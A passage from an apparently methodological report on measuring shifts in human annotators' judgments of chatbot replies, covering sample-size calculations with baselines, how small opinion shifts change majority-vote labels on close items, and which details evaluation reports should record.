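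A baseline measure, such as each person's answers before the experiment, reduces the number of people required. Much of the spread in the final answers comes from differences between people that existed at the start, and the analysis can remove the part that the baseline predicts. If the baseline and final answers have a correlation of *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With *r* = 0.8, it falls to 36% of what it would be without the baseline.

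| Effect to detect | People per group | With a baseline correlated 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD, as after one open conversation about basic income | 120 | 44 |
| 0.14 SD, the earlier estimate for graders who discussed their standard with a chatbot | 800 | 290 |
| 0.034 SD, as after eight weeks of covert argument | 13,600 | 4,900 |

A single noisy rating makes a poor baseline. If it correlated with the final answer at 0.59, like the reliability in the Duke study, the largest experiment would still need about 8,900 people per group. Averaging each person's ratings across many items gives a better baseline.

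Velez and colleagues measured the covert effect in 2,566 people with a standard error of 0.018 SD. Simply comparing the groups' final answers would have given a standard error of about 0.040 SD, so the information they collected beforehand must have explained roughly four fifths of the variation in those answers. Even with that precision, a true effect of 0.034 SD would be significant in a two-sided test in only about half of new experiments.

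The number of items also limits how small a shift the frozen-model check can detect. With one label per item and a new batch each round, detecting a rise in agreement from 70% to 79% takes about 360 items per round, while detecting a rise from 70% to 73% takes about 3,550. Most test sets are therefore big enough to detect a large shift but not a small one.

### Small shifts and close decisions

Even an average shift too small to notice in a survey can change gold labels, because a majority vote turns a narrow lead into a single answer. Suppose raters' opinions of a chatbot reply follow a bell curve, and each rater accepts the reply if it seems good enough. A close item is one that half of raters would accept, and a clear item is one that 95% would.

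| Item and shift toward acceptance | Raters who accept | Chance that most of 3 accept | Chance that most of 101 accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, no shift | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Close, 0.034 SD | 51.4% | 52% | 61% |
| Close, 0.14 SD | 55.6% | 58% | 87% |
| Clear, no shift | 95% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |
| Clear, 0.14 SD | 96.3% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

The clear item keeps its label almost regardless of the shift. On the close item, a larger panel increases the shift's effect on the label, because averaging removes the raters' individual differences and leaves the shift they share.

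If a fifth of a test set is made up of such close items and the model accepts them all, a shift of 0.14 SD raises the model's agreement with the majority label by about 1.7 points with panels of three raters and 7.4 points with panels of 101. Evaluators can show this effect by publishing how many raters chose each label and reporting agreement separately for close and clear items.

### What an evaluation report should state

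*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit than the one by Mei and colleagues, also found gaps in how papers describe human labeling. It used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 computational-linguistics papers published from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported how annotators were recruited for 90% of tasks, but released the guidelines for only 34% and described any training for 19%. Papers in which people evaluated models gave fewer details than papers in which people built datasets. The audit grouped its questions under seven headings, none of which concerns help from AI.

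An evaluation report should state how well a frozen model agrees with the new labels and how well the new model agrees with older ones, in addition to the records of dates, aid and AI use recommended earlier. The entries below are invented, and their percentages come from the earlier example with old and new labels.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Date of the labels | November 2–13, 2026 |
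| Aid given | No suggestions shown; annotators worked under supervision without a chatbot |
| Annotators' AI use | 31 of 40 use a chatbot weekly, 12 of them for rating similar answers |
| Agreement of a frozen model | 79% with these labels, 70% with labels from 2023 |
| Agreement with older labels | The new model matches 82% of these labels and 74% of those from 2023 |

Evaluators should also report whether the older labels were public, since a new model may have memorized them. An evaluator who has neither a frozen model nor older labels should say so.
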